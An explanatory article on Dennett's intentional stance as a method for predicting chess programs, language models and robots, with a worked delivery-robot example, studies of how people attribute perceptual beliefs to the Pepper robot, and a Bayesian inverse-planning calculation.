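# The intentional stance as a tool for predicting artificial systems

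## Three ways to predict what a machine will do

The intentional stance is a method of predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. An observer works out what the system ought to believe and want in its situation, then expects it to do whatever those beliefs and desires make reasonable. People often use it on one another, mostly without noticing, and readily extend it to animals and machines. For example, a driver uses it when expecting a navigation app to avoid the ring road because it "thinks" there is a jam.

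In *Intentional Systems*, the American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) named the intentional stance and compared it with two other methods, the physical stance and the design stance. Since Franz Brentano in the nineteenth century, philosophers have used "intentional" to describe states that are about something, as a belief can be about a corridor. This technical sense has little to do with acting on purpose. Beliefs, desires and other states that are about something are called attitudes.

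### The chess computer

Dennett's example is a computer that plays chess. He asks how its opponent might predict the next move.

An observer who takes the physical stance predicts what a machine will do from its actual physical state and the laws of nature. For the chess computer, that means tracing the energy of each keystroke through every circuit until the machine prints its reply. This would work in principle, but it involves too many variables for anyone to complete, and Dennett calls the labour "pointless and herculean". The physical stance is practical when a single obvious fact decides the outcome. For example, a computer with no power, or one full of flood water, will not answer. An observer can foresee a breakdown only from this stance, except in the odd device designed to break after a certain time.

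The design stance ignores what the machine is made of and starts from what its makers built it to do. An opponent with a copy of the program could work out the computer's move by following the instructions by hand. The observer can divide the design into large parts that generate strategies and test their consequences, into smaller parts such as multipliers and dividers, or into transistors and switches. At every level, the prediction assumes that each part works as designed. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) gives the example of an alarm clock. Almost anyone can tell from its face when it will ring, without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. If the clock were filled with liquid helium, it would no longer work as designed, and predicting its behavior would require physics.

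Malfunction and complexity both limit the design stance, and complexity matters more for the chess computer. According to Dennett, the best chess programs were already too complicated in 1971 for their own designers to predict from the design stance.

The opponent's remaining option is the intentional stance, which means working out the best move and expecting the computer to play it. The opponent needs to know only the computer's goals (checkmate, winning pieces, defence), the rules that constrain it, and what information it has about the position, not its circuits or code. Like the design stance, the intentional stance assumes that the machine works as designed, but it also relies heavily on a second assumption, that the design is good enough for the machine to find the most rational move.

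Dennett calls such predictions "precarious" for four reasons. The opponent may misjudge what information the program has, such as whether it has a record of this opponent's weakness for exchanging knights and bishops. The program's goals and information may not determine a single best move. If they do, the opponent may be the worse player and fail to find it. The program may also contain a flaw, which nobody can foresee by asking what a flawless player would do. Human opponents of today's chess programs are always the worse players, so they can seldom predict the program's exact move this way, but they can safely assume it won't give its queen away for nothing.

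A prediction can be useful even if it doesn't identify a single move. A typical chess position allows many legal moves, but Dennett estimates that "perhaps half a dozen" have any merit. An observer who expects the machine to play one of those has ruled out most of its options. When the position forces a move, only one candidate remains.

The same person can use all three stances on the same machine without contradiction. In Dennett's account, a chess computer's opponent takes the intentional stance, an engineer who wants to improve the program takes the design stance, and a repairman takes the physical stance. The intentional stance is appropriate when the observer has reason to think the system is well designed for its ends and cannot in practice predict it from its program or its physics. Dennett finds that reason in natural selection for living things and in the programmers' skill for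 the chess computer. He treats the regular success of the predictions as a measure of that skill.

### The recipe in four steps

*True Believers* turns the method into a procedure:

1. Decide to treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out which beliefs it ought to have, in view of its situation and its purpose.
3. Work out which desires it ought to have, on the same grounds.
4. Predict that it will do what serves those desires if those beliefs are true.

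Suppose a human player leaves a knight where the computer could capture it. The observer first assumes that the computer plays sensible chess. It has access to the whole position and has searched several moves ahead, so it ought to believe that capturing the knight would lose it a rook. Its purpose is to win, and a rook is worth more than a knight, so it ought to want to keep the rook. The observer therefore predicts that the computer will leave the knight alone.

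The observer in this example inferred the machine's belief from the position on the board and its desire from the purpose of a chess program, without looking inside the machine. This is why the second and third steps use the word "ought". An observer can therefore apply the method to a system that has not yet done anything. Dennett claims only that the reasoning leads to a definite decision in many cases, and it will not when two moves are equally good.

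The fourth step relies on a notion of rationality. In the chess case, rationality means only that the design is optimal for given goals under given constraints.

### What the method leaves open about minds

None of this settles whether the chess computer has a mind. In 1971 Dennett thought doubts about that were misplaced, because he defined an intentional system only as one whose behaviour an observer can explain and predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it. An opponent who speaks instead of the computer's "information-store and goal-specifications" will predict the same move. The prediction doesn't depend on what the machine is made of, how it originated or whether it is conscious. Instrumentalism is the view that attributions of belief and desire are just tools for predicting behaviour, and that their usefulness does not imply that the system really has such states.

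The choice of words can still do harm. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) warned that "knows", "believes" and "thinks" encourage people to see language models as more human-like than they are. This matters for prediction as well as metaphysics. Someone who hears that a chatbot "believes" something may expect it to remember the belief next week, as a person would. That expectation can be false even if attributing the belief to the chatbot predicted its behavior well within one conversation.

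Dennett moved beyond the cautious position. In *True Believers* he holds that any system whose behaviour the strategy predicts reliably and in abundance is a believer in the fullest sense. An observer can choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether it would succeed is an objective matter. He imagines Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers from physics alone. They would still miss something real, that countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. Dennett calls his position a "milder sort of realism" because it allows for cases where the strategy fails. When a person deceives himself or seems to hold contradictory beliefs, the strategy may not yield a stable interpretation, and then there is no further fact about exactly what he believes.

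Interpretationism defines having attitudes, such as beliefs and desires, in terms of predictive success. In the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's 2025 formulation, a system has a given set of beliefs and desires exactly when the hypothesis that it is rational and holds them predicts its actions "sufficiently well" (quoted in Smolin and Wilder 2026, *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*). This condition is easy to meet. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) point out in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that very simple creatures could have attitudes under interpretationism, and that the view does not require consciousness.

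Some philosophers think that being interpretable as having beliefs and desires is not enough for a system to have them. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) separates pure interpretationism, on which it is enough, from supplemented versions that add a background condition. Dennett's condition, meant to exclude cases such as the thermometer, is that attributing beliefs and desires must explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for internal representations as well as dispositions to act. Such representations matter for prediction only if knowing about them lets an observer foresee behaviour that could not be foreseen from the system's observed behaviour alone.

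In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers introduces the terms quasi-belief and quasi-desire. A system has a quasi-belief if an observer can suitably interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief, and quasi-desires work the same way. Interpretationists use this test for belief itself, but Chalmers leaves open whether a quasi-belief is a real belief. An engineer can therefore ask whether a language model quasi-believes that it is writing code for Linux, which affects the functions it will call, without first settling what a belief is. The test does require behaviour consistent enough to interpret.

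### Language models

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To write a reply, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The choice usually involves some chance, so the same question can get different answers.

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers determined by training rather than written by hand. In the first stage, pretraining, an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next in a huge collection of text. In the second stage, post-training, developers adjust the weights further, using example conversations and scores for good and bad answers, until the model behaves like an assistant that follows instructions.

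This history limits what the design stance can do. Developers know what they trained the model for, so they can predict that it will answer in the user's language or decline certain requests. But they have no hand-written rules from which to work out its answer to a new question. They can run the model to find out, but that is observation, not prediction. They are in a similar position to Dennett's chess programmers, whose program had become too complex for them to predict from its design.

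A model's context window is the text it can process at one time. In a chat, this includes the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the user has supplied. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of course slides from Sorbonne Université, describes a language model on its own as a function from text to text with no memory between calls. A chatbot appears to remember the previous question because the surrounding software resends the earlier conversation each time. Software can also add stored notes, a list of goals, and a loop that calls the model repeatedly and turns its outputs into actions. The whole system is then called a language agent.

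Two users of the same model can see quite different behavior because their context windows contain different text. Smolin and Wilder use the word "instance" for a model together with the particular text in its context window. The distinction matters when an observer reaches the second step of the recipe. If one user has mentioned that she works on a Linux machine and the other has not, the weights are the same in both conversations, but only the first instance ought to believe that the code is for Linux.

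### A robot and two corridors

The calculation in the fourth step can be exact for a much simpler machine. Suppose a delivery robot has to carry a parcel across a building by one of two corridors. The long corridor always takes 5 minutes. The short one takes 2 minutes if it is open and 9 if it is blocked, because the robot then has to turn back.

An engineer who has measured the battery could predict from the physical stance that the robot will stop halfway. The programmer who wrote its route planner could predict its choice from the design stance by stepping through the code. A receptionist who has neither the measurements nor the code can still use the intentional stance, predicting the robot's choice from what it has reason to believe about the short corridor and what it is trying to achieve.

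Two numbers describe the belief and desire that the receptionist attributes to the robot. The first, *p*, is the robot's degree of belief that the short corridor is blocked, from 0 (certain that it is open) to 1 (certain that it is blocked). The second, *c*, is the largest number of minutes the robot would add to its journey to avoid the people who use the short corridor. Neither number has to be stored in the robot's memory. They are the receptionist's description of the robot, and she can judge that description by whether the robot goes where she expects.

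The expected cost of a route is the average of its possible costs, each weighted by how strongly the robot believes that it will have to pay it. For the short corridor, the robot gives weight 1 − *p* to a journey of 2 minutes and weight *p* to one of 9. It meets the people in either case, so *c* is added in full:

short corridor: 2(1 − *p*) + 9*p* + *c* = 2 + 7*p* + *c*

long corridor: 5

The 7 is the number of minutes a blockage adds. For this example, a rational robot is one that takes the corridor with the lower expected total in minutes. If *p* is 0.2 and *c* is 1, the total for the short corridor is 2 + 1.4 + 1 = 4.4 minutes, and the receptionist should expect to see the robot there. If the robot then receives a report of building work that raises *p* to 0.5, the total rises to 6.5 minutes, and she should look for it in the long corridor.

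## Working out what a system ought to believe and want

The receptionist has to supply two numbers herself: *p*, for the robot's belief that the short corridor is blocked, and *c*, for its wish to avoid people. If she has watched it make a hundred deliveries, she can pick numbers that fit its past routes. On the robot's first day, she has to ask what it ought to believe and want, as in the second and third steps of Dennett's recipe. This is called normative attribution. The "ought" is not a moral one. A burglar who has watched a family drive away ought to believe that the house is empty, and he ought to want to leave before they return.

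Datteri (2026) points out in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots* that prediction needs such a rule more than explanation does. If a robot vacuum cleaner's battery light comes on and the robot turns towards the kitchen, an observer can explain the turn by working backwards to attitudes that make it sensible: the robot believes that its battery is low and that the docking station is in the kitchen, and it wants to recharge. An observer who wants to predict the robot's next move has no action to work back from, and so needs another way to choose the attitudes.

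In "Three Kinds of Intentional Psychology", which Datteri quotes, Dennett writes that a system's beliefs depend on its "perceptual capacities, its epistemic needs, and its biography", that is, on what it can detect, what it needs to know and what has happened to it. Its desires depend on its biological needs and the most practicable ways of meeting them.

### True beliefs and basic desires

Dennett's account of belief starts with exposure, because people normally come to know about the things they have been near for long enough to notice. His working rule in *True Believers* is to credit a system with every truth that matters to its interests and that its experience has made available. A guest at a party could easily work out the ratio of people wearing glasses to people wearing trousers, but won't know it, because nobody cares. When a fact does matter, observers rarely accept ignorance as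 an excuse. Hardly anyone would believe a man who said he didn't know a gun was loaded if he had stood by, awake and sighted, while someone loaded it.

The rule slightly overestimates what people believe, since they forget even important things. It also leaves out false beliefs, which Dennett treats as exceptions whose origins must be explained. A man in a bar falsely believes that there is a snake on the next stool because he correctly believes that he seems to see one and that he is sitting a yard from the stool. Someone who believes a lie usually has true beliefs about who told it and how clever that person is. An illusion, a lapse of memory or a fraud introduces the error, but most of the beliefs around it are true. Dennett guesses that less than a tenth of a person's beliefs would fall outside the rule, although he doubts that anyone could agree on how to count them.

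A machine's false beliefs are often easier to trace to their source than a person's. A navigation app that sends a driver down a closed road probably has an old map. An observer who knows the map's date can predict the mistake before the app makes it.

The observer attributes desires in the same way. Dennett begins with survival, food, comfort, the absence of pain, procreation and entertainment, because nobody needs a further reason for wanting these. The observer then adds desires for whatever the system believes to be the best means to them. Attributing a strange or self-destructive desire requires a special explanation, just as attributing a false belief does.

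Language complicates this, because it lets people express desires that no observer could have worked out. Nobody could infer from a diner's general need for food that he wants a two-egg mushroom omelette and a half bottle of white Burgundy. Words can also make a desire look more exact than it was. Dennett imagines a customer who asks for baked beans and a waiter who replies, "How many?" Someone who tells a delivery robot to be at room 214 by three o'clock gives it a goal that no observer could derive from the robot's general purpose.

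Dennett's recipe puts beliefs before desires, but an observer cannot tell which truths are relevant to a system without some idea of what it wants. In practice, the observer has to start with a few basic desires, add the beliefs that bear on them, and then add the further desires that those beliefs make sensible. This is easy with people, because the observer shares their basic desires, but with a machine the observer must first work out what the basic desires are.

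### Charity, humanity and systems unlike us

Philosophers of language faced a similar problem when they asked how anyone could interpret a speaker of a completely unknown language. The interpreter knows neither what the speaker's words mean nor what the speaker believes, and must assume something about one to make progress on the other. The best-known assumption is the principle of charity, whose development Siantonas (2023) traces through Neil Wilson, W. V. Quine, Donald Davidson and Richard Grandy. In Davidson's version, the interpreter should interpret the speaker as mostly right, judging by the interpreter's own view of the facts. Grandy instead proposed a principle of humanity, under which the interpreter should suppose that the speaker's beliefs and desires relate to one another and to the world much as the interpreter's own do. Roughly, the interpreter asks what he or she would believe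 in the speaker's place, even if that belief would be false.

These principles can give different predictions about a machine. Suppose a cleaner moves a vacuum robot's docking station while the robot is working in another room, and an observer knows the new location. If she assumes the robot's beliefs are true, she will expect it to drive there. If she asks what she would believe in its position, with only a memory of where the station used to be, she will expect it to drive to the old location, which is the better prediction. Davidson's principle allows this prediction too, because he wanted interpreters to treat speakers as mostly right and allowed for mistakes that an interpreter could explain. But it gives her little help in finding the robot's mistake.

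The principle of humanity, which has an observer imagine herself in the system's place, is less reliable when the system's sensors detect different things than a person would. Consider a robot that finds its way with a laser scanner and comes to a glass door. The laser may pass straight through the glass, which gives the robot reason to believe that the way is clear. An observer who imagines herself at the door will picture the frame and the handle, and will expect the robot to stop. An observer can also underestimate what a robot knows. For example, a robot that reads radio tags may know what is inside a closed cupboard, while an observer imagining herself there would picture only the door.

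The observer can repair the principle by imagining herself in the robot's position with the robot's own sensors, memory and task. This removes almost everything specifically human from the principle and leaves the assumption that the system draws sensible conclusions from the information it has, which is also the core of Dennett's rule. Datteri describes a similar requirement in the work of the psychologist John Anderson, who predicted behaviour by assuming that it is well adapted to its environment. Anderson's description of the environment had to contain the features that the system could access, even if the observer could see others.

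An observer can still use charity in a more limited way, by starting from the assumption that a machine that does its job well has true beliefs about the things its job depends on. It will usually be right about them, since it would otherwise fail. She should be more careful when someone moves the machine to a new building or rearranges the old one, because its past success is no longer good evidence that its beliefs are true.

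### What a machine is for

Machines have no biological needs. Their basic desires have to come from their purpose, and it is not always obvious whose purpose counts.

Dennett examines this with a soft-drink machine built in the United States to accept quarters. When someone inserts a quarter, the machine enters a state that its owners treat as meaning "this is a quarter". It enters the same state when someone inserts a good enough metal slug, and the owners call that a mistake. In his example, a company then ships the machine to Panama, where the quarter-balboa for some years had the same weight, size and metal as the American quarter, so the machine accepts it too. If the local drinks company chose the machine because it could detect quarter-balboas, then accepting one is now correct and accepting an American quarter is a mistake, even though nothing inside the machine has changed. On Dennett's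 account, the machine's purpose depends on what someone selected it to do. If it had arrived in Panama by accident, it would have had no purpose there until someone saw a use for it.

Philosophers such as John Searle and Jerry Fodor accept this account for vending machines but reject it for people. They hold that a machine's states mean something only because of how people use them, while human thoughts have a meaning of their own. Dennett replies that natural selection designed human beings too. He thinks no deeper fact could decide between two equally well-supported accounts of what something was designed for, whether it is a coin detector or a person.

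An observer who only wants predictions doesn't need to settle that dispute, but the vending machine shows a limit on what she can predict from purpose. The machine takes the same coins in both countries. If she knows its purpose, she can tell which coins it would be wrong to accept and what the owners may do about such errors. Dennett expects the owners to fit a better detector if slugs become common. But she can't tell from the purpose which coins the machine will accept tomorrow. She can predict a machine's own behaviour from its purpose only when something has fitted the behaviour to the purpose, such as a programmer's work, training, or the machine's own ability to change its plans.

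Even a well-designed machine can depart from its builder's purpose. Dennett imagines a person who wants to sleep until the year 2401 and builds a robot to carry and protect the sleeping capsule. The builder will be unconscious for four centuries, so the robot has to make its own plans and choose lesser goals. Some of its projects may be unwise, and another robot may even persuade it to give up its mission. An observer who knew only the builder's purpose would then predict the robot badly, and would do better knowing its history.

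Observers cannot work out a system's purpose from its behaviour alone either. Any behaviour is the best way of achieving some goal, as Datteri notes in his account of Anderson, so an observer needs other evidence to decide which goal is the real one. Most artefacts offer plenty of evidence, such as the manual, the advertisement, the settings and the instructions a user has typed, but these may conflict. The delivery robot's manufacturer may have built it to be fast, while the manager who bought it wants it to keep out of people's way. The manager's wish is a reason to expect considerate driving only if it has reached the robot, for example through a setting in the route planner. Language models' goals are harder to identify because nobody writes down the goals that training gives them.

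### What the delivery robot ought to believe

Suppose the receptionist obtains the delivery robot's manual. She can now go through its sources of information and derive a belief from each.

| Source of information | What the robot ought to believe |
|---|---|
| Floor map and wheel counters | Where it is, and how long each corridor takes when clear |
| Log of earlier trips | The short corridor is sometimes blocked: 4 of the last 20 trips |
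| Radio messages from the building office | Which corridors have building work, if the office has reported it |
| Laser scanner at ankle height, with a range of a few metres | Something solid is close ahead, or nothing is |

The log shows four blocked trips in 20, so she can set *p* at 0.2. If nobody is using the corridor, the robot's expected time is 2 + 7 × 0.2 = 3.4 minutes by the short route and 5 minutes by the long one, so she should expect it to take the short route.

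One morning, workmen leave a row of desks in the short corridor. The receptionist can see them, but the office has not sent a message and the desks are beyond the scanner's range. If she assumes the robot knows what she knows, she sets *p* at 1, gets 9 minutes for the short route and predicts that the robot will take the long one. It takes the short one, meets the desks and turns back. She would have predicted this from the log, without knowing anything about the robot's program.

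The next morning the desks have gone and a party of visitors fills the short corridor. The receptionist keeps *p* at 0.2. She knows from the manual that the programmer set the robot to accept up to 3 extra minutes to avoid people, so she sets *c* to 3. Her total for the short corridor is 2 + 1.4 + 3 = 6.4 minutes. She predicts that the robot will take the long corridor, but it drives into the crowded short one.

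Her mistake this time is about what the robot can perceive. The scanner measures distances, and a visitor's leg gives it the same kind of reading as the leg of a chair. The robot will stop before it hits anyone, but it has no sensor that could tell it there are people in the corridor. Its wish to avoid them can affect its route only if it believes that they are there. If *q* is the strength of that belief, from 0 to 1, the expected cost of the short corridor is:

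2 + 7*p* + *qc*

The receptionist assumed that *q* was 1. But the robot had no information about people, so its *q* ought to be 0, which brings the total back down to 3.4 minutes. With these numbers, the robot would change its route only if *q* were above about 0.53. A timetable of visits, sent by radio, could have raised *q* that far without a new sensor.

From the front desk, the robot looks as if it does not care about people, because it would take the same corridor whether it was unaware of them or indifferent to them. The receptionist can tell which it is from the manual. Most people who meet a robot have not read its manual, and they cannot safely assume that it has every sense its job seems to require. Dennett himself advises the builder of the capsule robot to give it no more power to tell things apart than it will probably need.

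### The perceptual belief problem

Thellman and Ziemke named this difficulty in *The Perceptual Belief Problem*. A robot's perceptual beliefs are what it knows or believes about its surroundings because of what it perceives. People near a robot often do not understand its perceptual system, so they cannot reliably judge what it knows about the objects and events around it. They then have trouble talking to it about those objects or adjusting to what it does.

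In *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots*, Thellman and Ziemke (2019) had already complained that there was plenty of research on whether people attribute mental states to robots, but very little on whether doing so helps people predict them. They recommended the false-belief task, which psychologists developed to study how people understand one another. The participant sees something change while the agent is not looking, and then has to predict what the agent will do. The agent's belief has to be false because, if it were true, the participant could predict the action from the facts alone, without thinking about the belief.

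In *Do You See what I See?*, Thellman and Ziemke (2020) ran four experiments with 155 participants, who watched videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot, with two containers in front of it. A ball went into one container. Someone drew a curtain in front of the robot and moved the ball to the other container, and the robot then had to point to the ball. An eye tracker recorded whether the participant glanced at one of the robot's arms before it moved. A glance at the arm on the side of the old container suggested that the participant thought the robot had missed the move.

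With a blackout curtain, 11 of the 13 recorded glances went to the arm on the old side. The participants apparently assumed that the robot, like them, could not see through the curtain. With a transparent shower curtain, only 4 of 10 glances went to the old side, which is no better than chance. A person would have seen the ball move, but the participants did not agree about whether the robot had. In a practice round without a curtain, 20 of 22 glances went to the correct arm.

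In the second experiment, the researchers kept the blackout curtain but used containers that made distinctive sounds, so a person behind the curtain could have worked out where the ball was. All 8 recorded glances went to the same arm. Thellman and Ziemke conclude that participants expected the robot to hear the move, and take this as a sign that people strongly assume robots are like themselves. However, their text places the glances on the left arm, the side of the old container. By their own scoring, that would mean participants expected the robot *not* to hear the move. One of these statements must be a mistake, and until someone checks them against the data, this experiment only weakly supports their conclusion.

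The third experiment tested whether people learn from watching the robot. Participants from the first experiment saw five trials in which the robot did the opposite of what a human would do, either finding the ball despite the blackout curtain or failing to find it despite the transparent one. On the first trial, 26% of predictions were correct. Most of the improvement came after that single observation, with 64% correct on the second trial, followed by 73%, 75% and 69%. Participants may have changed their minds about the robot's eyesight, but they could have done as well by noticing that it always pointed to the ball, or always to the wrong container.

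In the last experiment, one group read a sentence about the robot's abilities before each video, for example that it could see through structures that humans can't. They predicted correctly in 24 of 38 cases (63%), compared with 16 of 36 (44%) for a group that read nothing. The difference was not statistically significant overall, although it was for the blackout curtain. Thellman and Ziemke conclude that verbal information may be of limited value. The results are also compatible with a useful effect that the experiment was too small to confirm.

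Participants made a measurable glance in only about 38% of trials, so the whole study is limited by small numbers. The researchers acknowledge that they could have missed a small or medium effect with the transparent curtain. They used videos of one type of robot, which had no working vision, so the experiments measured what people expect of a robot rather than how often they would be right about a real one. The firmest result is that, with the blackout curtain, people used their own eyesight as a guide to the robot's. This would have misled them if the robot had a sensor that worked through cloth.

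People can also credit a robot with beliefs about other minds. In *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, Thellman and de Graaf showed another 155 people a video in which a man or woman tried to trick Pepper by moving a ball while it looked away. Of these participants, 19% explained the robot's behaviour by saying it believed the human was deceiving it, though robots arguably have no working capacity for such beliefs. Those who gave this explanation were also less willing to accept unfair offers from the robot in a negotiation task.

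Designers can make a robot's perceptual beliefs easier to work out by having it explain itself, although *Causal explanations for robot decisions and beliefs* (2026) describes how hard it is to generate explanations automatically when a robot makes long sequences of decisions from noisy information. They can also have the robot signal what it has perceived just before acting on it. *How Can We Make Robots Intelligible?* reports that people stop seeing the perception as the cause of the action if the signal comes after the action or more than 600 milliseconds before it. The signals also have to match the robot's behaviour more than 90% of the time. A lamp on the delivery robot that lit up whenever the scanner found an obstacle would meet the receptionist's need cheaply. If she saw it light up in the same way for a visitor and a chair, she would have good reason to doubt that the robot could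 tell them apart.

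## Why beliefs and desires have to be attributed together

A receptionist who sees a delivery robot drive into a crowded corridor cannot tell from its route whether it is unaware of the visitors or indifferent to them. A belief leads to action only in combination with a desire and other beliefs, so an observer can explain a single action with many different sets of beliefs and desires. Holism is the view that no belief or desire implies any behaviour on its own, and that observers therefore have to attribute them as a set.

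Dennett gives the example of a mouse that can see a cat waiting at one mousehole and cheese at another. Anyone would expect it to go to the cheese. This prediction uses two beliefs, about where the cat and the cheese are, and two desires, to eat and to avoid danger. A mouse that didn't mind cats could have the same belief about the cat, but the belief would give it no reason to keep away.

Holism also limits what an observer can learn from a failed prediction. If the mouse runs to the cat, the observer has made a mistake somewhere in the set of attributed beliefs and desires, but the failure doesn't show where. According to Dennett, people first suppose that the agent lacked some information or ranked its goals differently, and only later doubt that it is rational. The receptionist did this when she revised the belief she had attributed to the robot about the visitors but still assumed it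 wanted to avoid them.

### Why definitions by behaviour failed

Davidson (1970) argues in *Mental Events* that mental concepts can't be defined one by one in terms of behaviour, as some twentieth-century philosophers had hoped. Suppose we say that a man believes there is life on Mars if he makes the sound "Yes" when someone makes the sound "Is there life on Mars?" This shows what he believes only if he understands English, answers intentionally and takes the sounds as a question. Adding these conditions to the definition brings back the mental concepts it was supposed to avoid, and every later repair does the same. In Davidson's words, beliefs and desires produce behaviour only "as modified and mediated by further beliefs and desires", and the list of these has no end.

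An engineer would have the same trouble with the robot. Suppose she defines "the robot believes that the short corridor is blocked" as "the robot takes the long corridor". A robot that avoids people may take the long corridor without believing that the short one is blocked. If she adds "and it does not mind people", her definition includes a desire. She could replace the desire with more behaviour, such as driving through crowds elsewhere in the building. But that behaviour would show that the robot doesn't mind people only if the robot believes the crowds are there.

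Davidson offers these failures as hints in support of a larger thesis, that no strict laws connect mental events with physical ones. He accepts that rough generalisations are useful. If mental events of one kind have usually gone with physical events of another, that is often a good reason to expect the same again. The receptionist can therefore expect the robot to take the long corridor when it believes the short one is blocked, provided its other attitudes stay much the same.

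Davidson also makes a stronger claim, that an attitude gets its content from its place in the whole pattern. He compares attitudes with lengths. Giving one rod a length makes sense only if rods in general obey certain rules, for example that if the first is longer than the second and the second longer than the third, the first is longer than the third. He thinks attitudes depend on one another even more closely. If a robot stores the word "blocked" but never connects it with obstacles, detours or delays, it is hard to see why anyone would credit it with the belief that a corridor is blocked. An observer can reject this stronger claim and still face the receptionist's problem, which arises because her evidence bears on beliefs and desires only in combination.

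In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) defines beliefs and desires together. He imagines someone who knows every physical fact about a man named Karl and has to work out what Karl believes, desires and means. In Lewis's view, common sense contains a rough theory of how beliefs and desires relate to each other, to what a person perceives and to what he does. Karl's beliefs and desires are whatever states, taken as a system, more or less fit this theory.

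Two of Lewis's principles are especially relevant to prediction. Under the Rationalization Principle, Karl's attitudes must give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis takes this to mean that Karl's actions should have maximum expected utility given his beliefs and desires. Expected utility is an average like the robot's expected cost, but it averages utilities, which are numbers for how much Karl values each outcome. Under Lewis's version of charity, Karl must also have attitudes that his evidence and training gave him reason to have. Lewis preferred to apply both principles together. He objected to a method drawn from Davidson's work because it used Karl's actions to correct the desires attributed to him but not the beliefs.

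Asking Karl would not avoid the problem because, as Davidson argues in *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), an interpreter has to work out a speaker's meanings and some of his beliefs together. The same applies to a machine with a screen. If the delivery robot displays "short corridor: 20%", the receptionist needs to know whether this is the chance that the corridor is blocked or the chance that it is clear, and whether the route planner uses the number.

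### The corridor inequality

Suppose the building office starts sending the robot a timetable of visits, showing when people will be in the short corridor. A new receptionist doesn't have the robot's log or manual. She knows only that the long corridor takes 5 minutes, and that the short one takes 2 minutes when open and 9 when blocked. On a busy morning, she sees the robot take the long corridor.

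With *p* for the robot's belief that the short corridor is blocked and *c* for its wish to avoid people, the expected total for the short corridor is again 2 + 7*p* + *c*. A rational robot prefers the long corridor exactly when this is more than 5:

7*p* + *c* > 3

If *c* is 0, *p* has to be above 3/7 (about 0.43), and if *p* is 0, *c* has to be above 3. Endless combinations in between also work, such as a *p* of 0.2 with a *c* of 2. The robot may expect an obstruction and not mind people, or it may be certain that the way is clear but strongly prefer to avoid people. The receptionist cannot tell which, because she has one inequality and two unknowns.

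That night the robot makes the same trip with the corridor empty, and it takes the short route. If *p* has not changed, she can learn something about the robot's desires. There is nobody to avoid, so the total for the short corridor is 2 + 7*p*. The robot preferred this to 5 minutes, so 7*p* is below 3. In the morning 7*p* + *c* was above 3, so *c* must be above zero, which means the robot was willing to take longer to avoid people.

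She still cannot tell how much longer. If *p* is 0.42, a *c* of 0.07 is enough to explain the morning trip, but if *p* is 0.1, *c* has to be more than 2.3.

Even this conclusion depended on several assumptions. She assumed that the robot was equally confident about the corridor on both trips. If workmen often leave things there during the day and clear them away in the evening, *p* might be 0.5 in the morning and 0.1 at night. The totals would then be 5.5 and 2.7 minutes with *c* at zero, so the robot would take the routes she saw even if it didn't care about people. She also assumed that the corridors took the same time on both trips, that the robot knew when people were present, and that no other desire changed between day and night. A robot instructed to keep the short corridor quiet during office hours, for example, would take the same routes.

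### Inverse planning

The receptionist reasoned backwards, from what the robot did to the beliefs and desires that would make it rational. Inverse planning turns this into a calculation using Bayes's rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence. The observer starts with a probability for each possible set of attitudes, multiplies it by the probability that an agent with those attitudes would have acted as this one did, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For the robot, the rule is:

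P(*p*, *c* given the route) ∝ P(the route given *p*, *c*) × P(*p*, *c*)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that *p* is 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5, that *c* is 0, 1 or 3, and that all nine pairs are equally probable at first. The table gives 7*p* + *c* for each pair.

| | *c* = 0 | *c* = 1 | *c* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| *p* = 0.3 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 5.1 |
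| *p* = 0.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 6.5 |

A rational robot would take the long corridor on the busy morning only if it had one of the six pairs above 3. After that trip, each of those six pairs has a probability of 1/6, and the other three have a probability of 0. The night trip rules out every pair in which *p* is 0.5, which leaves three pairs with a probability of 1/3 each: *p* = 0.3 with *c* = 1, *p* = 0.1 with *c* = 3, and *p* = 0.3 with *c* = 3.

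The receptionist has to keep track of the pairs, not only the two numbers separately. After the morning trip, there is a 1/6 chance that *c* is 0 and a 1/6 chance that *p* is 0.1, but no chance that both are true. If she wrote down only the separate chances, she would lose the fact that these two values can't occur together.

To predict the next trip, she works out what the robot would do with each remaining pair and adds up the probabilities. With any of the three pairs, the robot would take the long corridor on another busy morning. If a slow new door made the long corridor take 6 minutes, the robot would choose it only if 7*p* + *c* were above 4. That is true of only one pair, so she should give the long corridor a probability of 1/3.

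In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) proposed that people reason this way when they watch others act, and presented the idea as a precise form of the intentional stance. In their first experiment, 16 participants watched short animations of a dot moving across a 17-by-9 grid with a wall in the middle and three possible goals. The researchers told them the dots were intelligent aliens, each heading for a goal. Each animation stopped partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. The 99 animations varied the dot's path, the position of one goal and whether the wall had a gap.

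The participants paid attention to efficiency. While the dot was going around a solid wall by the shortest route to both A and B, they rated those goals about equally likely. Once it had passed the wall, a step towards one of them was enough for participants to decide between them. If the wall had a gap that the dot didn't use, they rated B much lower early on, because a dot heading for B could have saved time by going through the gap.

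The researchers compared these ratings with the predictions of four models. One assumed a single fixed goal, another allowed the goal to change along the way, a third allowed a stop before the final goal, and the last used only the dot's most recent move. The model with changing goals fitted best, and Baker and colleagues report that it predicted the ratings very accurately. However, they had adjusted its settings to fit the participants' answers and had drawn the dot's paths themselves. The experiment is therefore good evidence about how people infer goals in a simple maze, but it does not test whether their inferences would be right about a real machine.

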